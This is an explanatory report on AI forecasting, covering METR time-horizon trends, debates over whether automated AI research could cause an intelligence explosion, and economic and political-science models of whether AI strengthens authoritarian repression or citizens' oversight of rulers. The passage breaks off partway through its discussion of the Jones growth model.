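# Forecasting AI's effects on society: authoritarian control and the intelligence explosion

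## What is being forecast, and why trend lines are not enough

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect economies, governments and ordinary life. Two of its most disputed subjects are political power and the speed of AI progress. Some forecasters expect AI to help rulers repress opponents more than it helps citizens hold rulers to account. Some, often the same people, expect AI progress to become self-accelerating once AI systems do AI research.

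Many arguments on both subjects start from a trend line. Trend extrapolation is forecasting by extending a measured series, on the assumption that its causes keep working as before. The method appeals mainly because the forecaster does not need to know what those causes are. In a causal model, the forecaster specifies the causes and their strengths, so a change in one cause changes the forecast.

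Trend lines and economic models can conflict. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, presents both in its summary of a pilot study on research and development (R&D), *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. According to the summary, if recent trends hold, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade. Some economic models predict that such agents, doing AI research, could then compress many years of progress into months. But if those models are right, the recent trends will not hold, because human researchers produced the progress behind those trends and would no longer be doing most of the work.

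### What a small change in the causes does to a forecast

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. If it triples every year, after three years it is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times higher. But if each tripling takes 20 percent less time than the last, perhaps because better AI helps to find the next improvement, the triplings take 1 year, then 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. In general, *n* triplings take (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 0.2 years, so about 4.1 triplings fit into three years, and efficiency ends up about 91 times higher.

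| Years from the start | Steady tripling | Each tripling 20 percent quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 91 |
| 4 | 81 | about 2,800 |
| 5 | 243 | no finite value |

At the end of year two, the forecasts are 9 and 12, and the error in any real estimate of algorithmic efficiency would be larger than that gap. By the end of year four, they differ by a factor of more than 30. The starting pace is plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the efficiency gain since 2019 at a factor of 700 on one simple measure, or about 2.5 times a year.

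### The time horizon

The best-known series in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

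A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are. The agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. It also can't do everything a person does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, unlike the work in most jobs. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with no background in the project could get done in that time.

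METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It forecast that agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for two to four more years. The pace has since looked faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks instead of 170, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on this version. Extrapolating from there for a year gives about 19, 37 or 92 hours, depending on the rate. A forecaster extending the trend therefore has to choose when it starts, and METR adds that its estimate of the pace also depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

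*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly such a forecast can go wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and chose a median forecast of 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. By early March METR's estimate for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

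An interval that wide shows how close the best models had come to the top of the test. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. In November 2026, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. The slope of the trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

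A stable trend in AI time horizons can still mislead if the scale is uneven, and it probably is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks across 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's revised figures put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in early 2025. The leading models crossed the easier range between those dates, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each added unit is the same amount of improvement, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on what someone chose to measure.

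### Was there an acceleration, and what caused it?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a partial check. It is a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, on four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, so Fithian's flat stretch cannot be the whole explanation.

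A pair of straight lines fit best, one for older models and one two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But several curves that keep accelerating fit well too, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The three measures also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

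A line with one bend and a curve that keeps steepening can both fit the same data, but they diverge as soon as the data end. A forecaster needs a view about causes to choose between them. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Companies could expand it quickly because it started from a small share of their computing power. That source of growth runs out once reinforcement learning takes a large share, and the post predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

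In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd works through the same problem for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The jump might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute (the computing power used to build a model). In either case, the faster pace should not last. It should continue if the models are learning general skills that carry over from long tasks to longer ones, or if AI is making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two explanations more plausible, for reasons that a trend line could not show.

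There is reason to expect the causes behind these trends to change. So far people have done AI research, only thousands of them work at the frontier, and each took years to train. A company with an AI system able to do their job could copy it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. They would work fast and cheaply. Todd puts the cost of an hour-long coding task at about $0.30 for AI and $30 for a person. The company would also no longer need to recruit people able and willing to do the work. Research effort would then grow with the supply of chips and the quality of the AI, so the trend from years of human research would be a poor guide to future progress.

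Extrapolating a trend can also overestimate AI progress. Chips or electricity may run short, and success on tidy tasks may not carry over to untidy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 80 percent success are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work.

### The decline of democracy as a trend line

Political scientists also extend trend lines. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to measure hundreds of attributes of political systems. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines measures of free and fair elections, the freedoms those elections require, the rule of law, and the ability of courts and legislatures to restrain the government.

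*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to the end of 2025. The average across countries has fallen 10 percent from its peak of 0.41 in 2012. The average weighted by population has fallen 30 percent from its peak of 0.39 in 2003, back to its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries moving towards autocracy, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 moving towards democracy, down from 27.

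Ten more years at the same average pace would bring the country average to about 0.34 and the population-weighted average to about 0.22. The gap shows how much a "world trend" depends on the weighting. The larger problem is again the causes. Both averages began falling long before the present generation of AI systems, so most of the decline must have other causes. Among the 44 countries moving towards autocracy, 32 governments have used media censorship and 30 have repressed civil society. Extending the line assumes that such tactics will keep requiring about as much money and effort, and meeting about as much resistance, as they do now.

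That assumption is weak because repression has always taken staff. People have to read letters, follow suspects, sign orders and clear squares, and any of them may refuse, leak, or do the job badly on purpose. A government with capable AI could run copies of one good AI censor on every message as people send it, for a small sum per message, without worrying that the censor sympathised with the crowd. Other states could also use tactics that were once limited to rich or well-staffed ones.

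Yet the same properties also let a newspaper with three reporters use AI to read ten thousand procurement contracts in a night, a job it could never have hired enough people to do. We can't tell from the V-Dem series which of these effects will be larger.

### Authoritarian bias

In this report, "authoritarian bias" means the hypothesis that AI strengthens rulers' means of repression more than citizens' means of resisting rulers and holding them to account. Repression here means action by those in power to prevent or punish political opposition, including surveillance, censorship and force.

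The hypothesis is that AI will help repression more than it helps opposition to it. If AI doubles what a secret police force can do but triples what its opponents can do, the hypothesis is false, even though repression has become more capable. It would be true if AI helped the police only slightly and the opposition not at all. A list of governments that have bought AI surveillance is therefore not enough to test the hypothesis without evidence of what journalists, courts and protesters gained over the same period.

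People sometimes use similar words to describe a chatbot's political opinions, meaning whether its answers favour strong leaders or excuse censorship. Those opinions may matter for persuasion, but a model that praises free speech in conversation can still help a dictator by sorting messages into permitted and forbidden.

The hypothesis also covers two political processes that need separate evidence. One is the tightening of control in an established dictatorship, where the ruler already controls the courts and the press, and AI could make that control cheaper or more thorough. The other is democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media or rights in a country that has them, which a leader can achieve only by getting past legislators, judges, officials and voters. Nord and colleagues also distinguish backsliding in traditionally stable democracies from deepening autocracy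 in states that were already autocratic, and they identify a third pattern, reversal in countries that became democratic only in the late 20th or early 21st century. By their measure, legislative constraints on the executive in the United States fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral parts of the index held steady.

A study of cameras and protest in an autocracy provides little evidence about whether AI would help a president bypass a legislature. The index is better at measuring democratic backsliding than tighter control in existing autocracies, because a country that already scores close to zero can barely fall further, even if its police become much more efficient.

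### Three meanings of "intelligence explosion"

The idea of runaway progress is much older than these data. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

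Good described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. His claim that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion is too strong, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

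Writers since Good have used "intelligence explosion" for at least three different things. GovAI uses it to mean years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case where capabilities become infinite in finite time (a finite-time singularity). They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power don't grow.

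Compression and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. If companies bring in AI researchers once and progress then runs ten times faster at a constant rate, a decade of progress is compressed into a year, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows 3-fold one year, 3.1-fold the next and 3.2-fold the year after, with researchers and chips held fixed, the acceleration sustains itself, but for a long time hardly anyone would notice. Efficiency in this second case also stays finite at every date, whereas the shrinking triplings in the table reach infinity after exactly five years, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to five. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a model with a singularity must stop applying by the date of that singularity.

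GovAI's sense of "intelligence explosion" is the most useful, because legislatures and courts would fall behind if AI progress were compressed into less time, whatever mathematical form that progress took.

Much apparent disagreement is about these definitions. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027. Their date is for the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They moved the date earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled. Two months before, Cunningham and colleagues had calculated that the feedback from AI to AI research was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Both can be right, because a company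 could reach Lifland's milestone in 2027 and a shortage of chips could then hold its progress to a fast but steady rate.

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. Naam doubts that the measured gains extend to messy work, while Lifland and colleagues think an AI-driven speed-up is already under way. More data could narrow this factual disagreement.

### What kinds of evidence there are

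Formal models, meaning sets of equations about rulers and citizens or about researchers and chips, show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. They are the best guide to what would have to be true for either forecast to be right, but they can't show whether those conditions hold. To get evidence on that, political scientists compare places or periods with more and less surveillance or propaganda, and can sometimes estimate the effect on protest or on a regime's survival. These estimates are for the technology in use during the years studied. Estimates from past AI progress are limited in the same way, because they supply the numbers that a model of AI research needs but come from a time when people did nearly all the research.

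Records of deployed systems can show that a ministry or an opposition movement used a particular tool, but this does not show that the tool changed the outcome. Measurements inside AI companies are the most direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research now, though the companies decide what to release. Experiments can isolate the effect of AI help by assigning it at random, but they usually test small tasks over hours or weeks.

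Scenarios, detailed stories of how events might unfold, can expose a step that nobody has thought through, but they are easy to mistake for predictions. Expert forecasts at least come with probabilities, but they draw on everything above, including its gaps. Two experts who give different years for the intelligence explosion may also be predicting different events.

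## Models of how AI changes the cost of political control

In its last years, East Germany's political police, the Stasi, employed around 90,000 people and used roughly 190,000 informants to monitor about 16 million inhabitants. That is about one watcher for every 60 people. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Page (2026) uses these figures to show that cost was the system's main limit. With AI, a state could assign an agent to every citizen for a fraction of the money. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance.

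Cheaper surveillance alone does not show that AI favors authoritarianism. Political scientists and economists have proposed several mechanisms through which AI could strengthen or weaken authoritarian control. A few are presented as formal models with proofs, but most are verbal arguments, which give the direction of an effect and rarely its size.

### Complementarity: AI is worth more to whoever holds the data

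Rulers and civil society groups can both use AI, but Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, argue that rulers gain more when AI improves for everyone because they have more data to use with it. In economic terms, AI and data are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more useful. A government holds tax files, identity photographs and health records, while a human rights group has its own notes and whatever the government publishes.

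Chu and colleagues prove that if this assumption holds, advances in AI and communications technology give rulers in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies better control over civil society, and democracy erodes. They also report cross-country data that fit the argument. But when the assumption fails, civil society can gain more.

AI that is available to both sides can widen or narrow the state's advantage over civil society, depending on how much data each side has. Suppose each side's strength is *b* + *A* × *D*, where *b* is its strength without AI, *A* is the quality of the AI that both sides can use, and *D* is the data each side can use it on. In this invented example, the state has *b* = 100 and *D* = 50, and civil society has *b* = 10 and *D* = 3. Without AI (*A* = 0), the state is 10 times as strong. At *A* = 10, the strengths are 600 and 40, so the state is 15 times as strong.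 If civil society had 8 units of data instead of 3, the state would still have about six times as much data, but the strengths at *A* = 10 would be 600 and 90, making the state less than 7 times as strong.

In this version, the state's power grows relative to civil society's only if the state has more data in proportion to the power it already had (*D* divided by *b*) than civil society does. Most states already had a lot of power, so they need a lot of data to meet this condition. The gap between the two sides still widens, from 90 units to 510, so whether AI favors the state also depends on whether ratios or gaps in power decide political contests.

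Chu and colleagues' assumption is most plausible for surveillance. Face recognition needs a file of named faces, and usually only the state has one for the whole population. The assumption is weaker for work on public documents. A language model that can explain a budget probably helps a small opposition party more than the finance ministry, which already employs people who understand budgets. Laws can also change how much data each side has. Publishing government contracts and court rulings raises civil society's *D*, while forbidding ministries to merge their files lowers the state's.

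AI's effect on political control also depends on where a country starts. Acemoglu (2024) applies to AI a framework from *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book written with James Robinson, in which liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other's power roughly in balance. Acemoglu finds AI's current direction worrying but thinks developers could take a less repressive one. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the same framework to artificial general intelligence and describe two ways a country could lose this balance. Surveillance could produce a "despotic Leviathan", or groups with powerful AI could erode the state's legitimacy until it becomes an "absent Leviathan". On this view, AI could upset the balance in a fragile democracy even if a secure one would withstand the same pressure. According to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*,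 from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the effects also depend on the capacity of institutions, the strength of civil society and how governments adopt the technology.

### Replaced cooperation: fewer people who can refuse

The numbers above don't account for the possibility that a state's officials, police officers and soldiers may not cooperate with its leaders. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they want or do. Officials are becoming easier to monitor because governments are collecting more data on them and AI tools can merge and analyse records that used to sit in separate systems. An illiberal leader can then identify and punish large numbers of officials who seem disloyal.

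Nagawa writes about monitoring officials more closely, but a leader might also replace them with AI. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview by Gultasli, the public administration scholar Jason Anastasopoulos starts from the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to do a delegated task as you intended. Politicians lack the expertise to run an environmental programme, so they hand it to experts who have preferences of their own. An AI system chosen to match the politicians' preferences could do the work without this problem. Bullock and colleagues list automating officials' discretionary decisions among the main ways AI could upset the balance between state and society.

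Suppose an unlawful order takes 100 people to carry out, and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking or refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody leaks or refuses is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If monitoring frightens the staff enough to cut each person's chance to 0.5 percent, that rises to 61 percent. If AI does most of the work and only 10 people have to take part, it rises to 82 percent without extra monitoring. With both changes, it is 95 percent.

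Refusals are seldom independent. Soldiers check whether others are firing, and one resignation can prompt a dozen more. A large staff is therefore more likely than this sum implies to obey or refuse as a group.

The argument is strongest for office work, because AI can read files and draft decisions, but clearing protesters from a square takes people or machines on the spot. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) expects drones to reduce governments' need for soldiers but not to eliminate it in the near term. Monitoring a soldier's messages is much easier than replacing the soldier, but messages sent in a quiet month may poorly predict what the soldier will do when facing a crowd.

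A ruler who automates also comes to depend on the people who design and run the systems. Anastasopoulos warns that automated decisions could reflect the interests of the companies that design them. If 200 engineers replace 100,000 clerks, far fewer people can refuse orders, but each engineer can do more damage than a clerk could.

Powerful allies are another constraint on rulers. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that AI industries may create new elites who owe their success to the leader, and that the leader would then rely less on party officials and generals. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. In Kaire's research on economic liberalisation, dictators with strong elites often cracked down on the opposition to reassure those elites, which dictators with weak elites did not have to do. A ruler who needs the old elite less might therefore jail fewer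 people and still be harder to remove.

### Lost bargaining power: when the state can do without its citizens

Rulers also need people they do not employ. Citizens produce goods, pay taxes and, in many countries, have fought in mass armies. A government that needs these things has a reason to offer citizens something in return.

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) treats the choice between democracy and dictatorship as a comparison of costs. People accept elections they might lose if they expect that to leave them better off than paying to impose a dictatorship. For the rich, the main cost of democracy is redistribution. They mind it more when inequality is high, and less when everyone is getting richer or when they can move their assets abroad. The cost of a dictatorship is the cost of keeping other people from voting, which depends on the technology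 of both the government and its opponents.

For example, say an elite expects to lose 20 units a year to redistribution under democracy. Ruling by force would cost it 10 in policing and another 20 in strikes, emigration and lost taxes. Democracy is cheaper, at 20 against 30. If machines then take over the work, those 20 units of losses disappear and dictatorship costs only 10. Policing costs the same as before, so workers' loss of bargaining power could weaken democracy even in a country that never bought a surveillance system.

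Political scientists call a similar pattern the resource curse. A government funded by oil needs few workers and little tax revenue, so it has less reason to bargain with its citizens. Von Knebel cites research finding that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule.

The rest of von Knebel's paper reviews theories of why democracies arose and why they lasted, and forecasts what large-scale automation would do to each cause. The forecasts are qualitative, with no probabilities and hardly any dates beyond a remark that large-scale automation seems particularly likely in the next five to ten years.

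| What helped democracy | How it helped | Von Knebel's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with rising equality | Elites had less to fear from redistribution | Growth continues or speeds up, but inequality may rise, so growth protects democracy less |
| Mass armies | Rulers extended the vote in return for military service and war taxes | Votes as payment for conscription become obsolete |
| Educated workers | Employers needed them, so they could bargain | Dependence on a large skilled workforce falls, though how far is unclear |
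| Innovation | Democracies may have invented more | No clear reason for a democratic advantage once AI does most of the inventing |
| Success in war | Democracies had loyal soldiers and better weapons | Automated weapons could make both advantages irrelevant |
| Use of information | Central planners could not process enough of it | Of all the advantages, arguably the most likely to vanish |

Von Knebel uses these forecasts to describe two plausible paths to autocracy. On the economic path, rising inequality makes redistribution more costly for elites, so they resist it harder and inequality rises further. Elites also need the population less and less. On the military path, governments stop depending on mass armies and can put down revolts more easily. Some of the resulting autocracies might be very stable if their rulers provided enough services to stay popular, as Gulf monarchies do.

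Von Knebel's review leaves out revolutions and studies transitions that leaders started or helped along, which biases it toward finding that giving up power served the leaders' interests. The reasons for granting the vote also differ from the reasons for keeping it. Voters who see their jobs disappearing can still vote to tax the owners of the machines. Boix expects something like this in rich democracies, where elections push politicians to respond. He is more pessimistic about poorer countries, which could lose factories as companies move automated production closer to rich consumers.

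The comparison with oil is also imperfect. Owners of an oil field cannot move it abroad to escape taxes, which is one reason they fear democracy. By Boix's logic, owners of mobile assets should tolerate elections more easily. AI models can be moved abroad in seconds, although data centres cannot. Von Knebel notes that experts disagree about whether data and computing power are the "new oil".

Much also depends on how complete automation becomes. Boix distinguishes "quasi-automation", which leaves highly skilled workers in demand, from full automation, in which owners of capital receive all the returns. In 2021 Boix thought quasi-automation more likely, partly because estimates at the time put low-skilled jobs at the greatest risk. Anastasopoulos now sees AI threatening intellectual and highly skilled work, which would weaken the group Boix expected to keep its leverage. But labour's share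 of income would have to fall much further to put the United States in the position of an oil state. In the figures Boix cites, it fell from about 64 percent after the war to 58 percent.

### The calibration dilemma: innocent people and missed opponents

In the models discussed so far, AI does what the ruler wants. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that prediction systems cannot do this reliably. A system that looks for threats only estimates probabilities, so someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the state acts. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more harmless people (false positives), while raising it catches fewer of both. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

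The dilemma is severe because organisers of opposition are rare. In a city of 1,000,000 people, 100 of them organisers, a system that catches 99 percent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 organisers and 9,999 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be organisers, even though the system could fairly be described as "99 percent accurate".

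| Harmless people wrongly flagged | Number of false positives | Organisers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9,999 | 1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | about 1,000 | 9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | about 100 | 50 percent |
| 0.001 percent | about 10 | 91 percent |

Anastasopoulos uses a harsher example in the interview with Gultasli, with 100 real threats and 100,000 people wrongly identified as threats. Those 100,000 may become opponents because of how the state treats them. Authoritarian rule rests partly on an understanding that people who comply will be left alone, and false positives break that understanding. The regime then loosens its controls, misses real threats and tightens again. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash", with China as their main example.

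They insist that the dilemma is "not a bug that disappears with the next update", but the table suggests that better systems could greatly reduce the part that comes from the rarity of organisers. Cutting false positives a hundredfold changes the list from almost all innocent to about half innocent, and a second check could achieve this. Suppose the state runs another system on the 10,098 people flagged, and this one also catches 99 percent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first system, about 98 organisers and 100 harmless people remain. AI agents could properly study 10,000 files overnight, a task for which the Stasi would have needed many investigators.

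The two systems' mistakes would probably be related, though. Both may wrongly flag an organiser's flatmate, who reads the same websites and goes to the same cafés. Errors also accumulate. A system that wrongly flags a different random 0.01 percent of a million people each month will have flagged about 12,000 of them at least once after ten years.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons for calling the problem structural, both harder to fix with better software. Citizens adapt by wearing masks, using coded language or moving to private chats, so a system trained on last year's opponents may miss this year's. Officials and party loyalists also have incentives to manipulate the figures. Even with unlimited data, a system could not identify every protest leader far in advance, because many people who lead protests had no plan to do so a week earlier.

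The trade-off is therefore permanent, but its size can change. How much it hurts a ruler also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Residents will notice if the police arrest 9,999 innocent people, but if a platform quietly shows those people's posts to fewer readers, most of them will never know, and the ruler can tolerate a very inaccurate list. The informants and secret policemen whom AI would replace also accused innocent people and missed real opponents, so AI could make thousands of mistakes and still be an improvement from the ruler's point of view. Anastasopoulos accepts that AI strengthens control in the short run and expects the problems to come later.

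Fear also makes up for some of an AI system's inaccuracy. In the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary of the research, Anastasopoulos says that much of AI's power for authoritarian leaders lies in the perception that the system sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. Opponents can undermine that perception by showing people how to evade the system. This should get harder as the system improves, because the perception will be closer to the truth.

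### The ruler's information problem: frightened people hide their views

A ruler also needs to know how many people are unhappy. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which repression makes a ruler less secure by hiding discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formal model, in which neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular the ruler is when repression is heavy enough. The ruler must then decide whether to send out the security forces without knowing whether there is a threat.

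Von Knebel forecasts that democracies will lose their advantage in using information because AI can process huge amounts of data in one place, which Soviet planners could not do. But processing data doesn't correct for people hiding their views. Suppose 0.8 percent of citizens complain about the government. It could be that 40 percent are unhappy and one in 50 of them dares to say so, or that 20 percent are unhappy and one in 25 dares. Reading ten million messages instead of ten thousand would let the ruler measure the 0.8 percent more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

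According to Anastasopoulos, regional leaders in China want Beijing to see stability, so they play down signs of unrest that AI systems detect. New systems then learn from the falsified reports, and the data becomes less accurate.

AI could help rulers get around some of this by tracking behaviour that is harder to fake than a political opinion. Page imagines agents that monitor people's online activity and their conversations with AI, and perhaps listen in on what they say to one another. People may be candid with a chatbot for a while, but they will become more careful once they learn that the state is listening. The ruler then faces Wintrobe's problem again, with one fewer source of information. Sensors that send data directly to the capital would at least bypass the regional officials.

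In the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, the opposition is as uncertain as the ruler. This matters because people often join a protest only if they expect many others to come. An AI system that measured public discontent would therefore be more valuable to the ruler if the public could not see its results. The ruler could then make concessions where anger was high and save the police for places where they were needed. The model's result does not depend on any particular technology, but a private source of accurate information would remove the uncertainty that creates the dilemma.

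### Cheap expertise: citizens who can check their rulers

Page also describes a good scenario, in which AI lets citizens check politicians' claims almost at once. Checking whether a statement is true, or whether it contradicts one from three years ago, currently takes time and expertise that most people lack. Politicians who expect to be checked have less reason to make dubious claims. AI could also monitor how politicians spend public money and what private interests they have. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results.

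AI helps anyone who is short of skilled labour, whatever their aims, and small organisations should gain the most. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) gives the example of a political challenger who can't afford advertisements or campaign materials. It also points out that foreign intelligence services, which used to need staff who knew the right languages, can now produce disinformation more cheaply.

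Page attaches two conditions, that AI agents serve their users and that competition and transparency keep AI companies from slanting information in favour of particular interests. Neither condition is likely to hold in a country where the government decides which chatbots people may use. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to research political questions became better informed, by about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search. Search engines have been available for decades and democracy has still declined, so the case for AI has to rest on tasks that a search cannot do, such as reviewing every expense claim in a parliament.

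A larger gap in the argument is that finding a fraudulent contract helps only if a newspaper can report it and a court or the voters can punish someone. In a democracy that is starting to backslide, those steps still work, and cheap expertise could make them work better. In an established dictatorship, the person who finds the contract may go to prison while those responsible for the fraud go unpunished. The complementarity model and Page's argument can therefore both be right, for different countries.

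### Observations that would tell the models apart

A fall in protests would be consistent with almost any of the pessimistic models, so it would be weak evidence for one over another. More specific observations would distinguish between them better.

| Model | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Control tightens most where governments hold the most usable data, even when civil society has equally good AI | Civil society gains ground despite having little data |
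| Replaced cooperation | Leaks and refusals inside ministries become rarer before anything changes on the streets | Governments adopt AI, but officials obstruct unlawful orders as often as before |
| Lost bargaining power | Rights shrink as labour's share of income and taxes falls, even without new surveillance | Voters who have lost their jobs win higher taxes on the owners of AI |
| Calibration dilemma | Waves of wrongful flags and public anger continue as systems become more accurate | Better systems bring fewer wrongful flags and no rise in missed opponents |
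| Ruler's information problem | Unrest keeps surprising governments that have good AI | Governments foresee unrest that the opposition itself did not expect |
| Cheap expertise | Small groups expose more abuses, and courts or voters act on them | Exposures rise, but no official loses a job or an election |

The best tests would come from events that change only one cause. If a government merges its databases without buying better AI, the complementarity model predicts tighter control, while the model based on lost bargaining power predicts no change. A new transparency law gives civil society more data without changing how many officials the ruler needs. Automating a tax office makes tax officials easier to replace but gives the ruler no new information about what people think in private.

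Timing can also help identify the cause. Monitoring officials could have an effect within months of a ministry installing the software, but workers would lose their bargaining power only once a whole economy stopped needing most of them. If democracy weakens sharply while employment is still high, lost bargaining power is unlikely to be the main cause.

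## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Automated AI research can keep speeding up only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists worked on this problem long before anyone could automate research, and most theories of an intelligence explosion extend one of their models.

### The Jones model: steady progress takes growing effort

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that the pace of new ideas depends on how much research people do and how many ideas they already have. Cunningham and colleagues apply this model to AI by treating algorithmic efficiency as the stock of ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the model like this:

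new improvements per year = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is the current level of the technology, *R* is research effort, δ is a constant that sets the overall pace, and ^ means "to the power of". The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements, but if it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as many. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

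If β is 0, the same effort improves the technology by the same percentage every year, but if β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage. For example, if β is 1 and a team of fixed size raises efficiency from 1 to 2 in its first year, efficiency reaches 3 after the second year and 4 after the third. The second doubling therefore takes two years, and the next takes four. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company would have to at least double its research effort every year.

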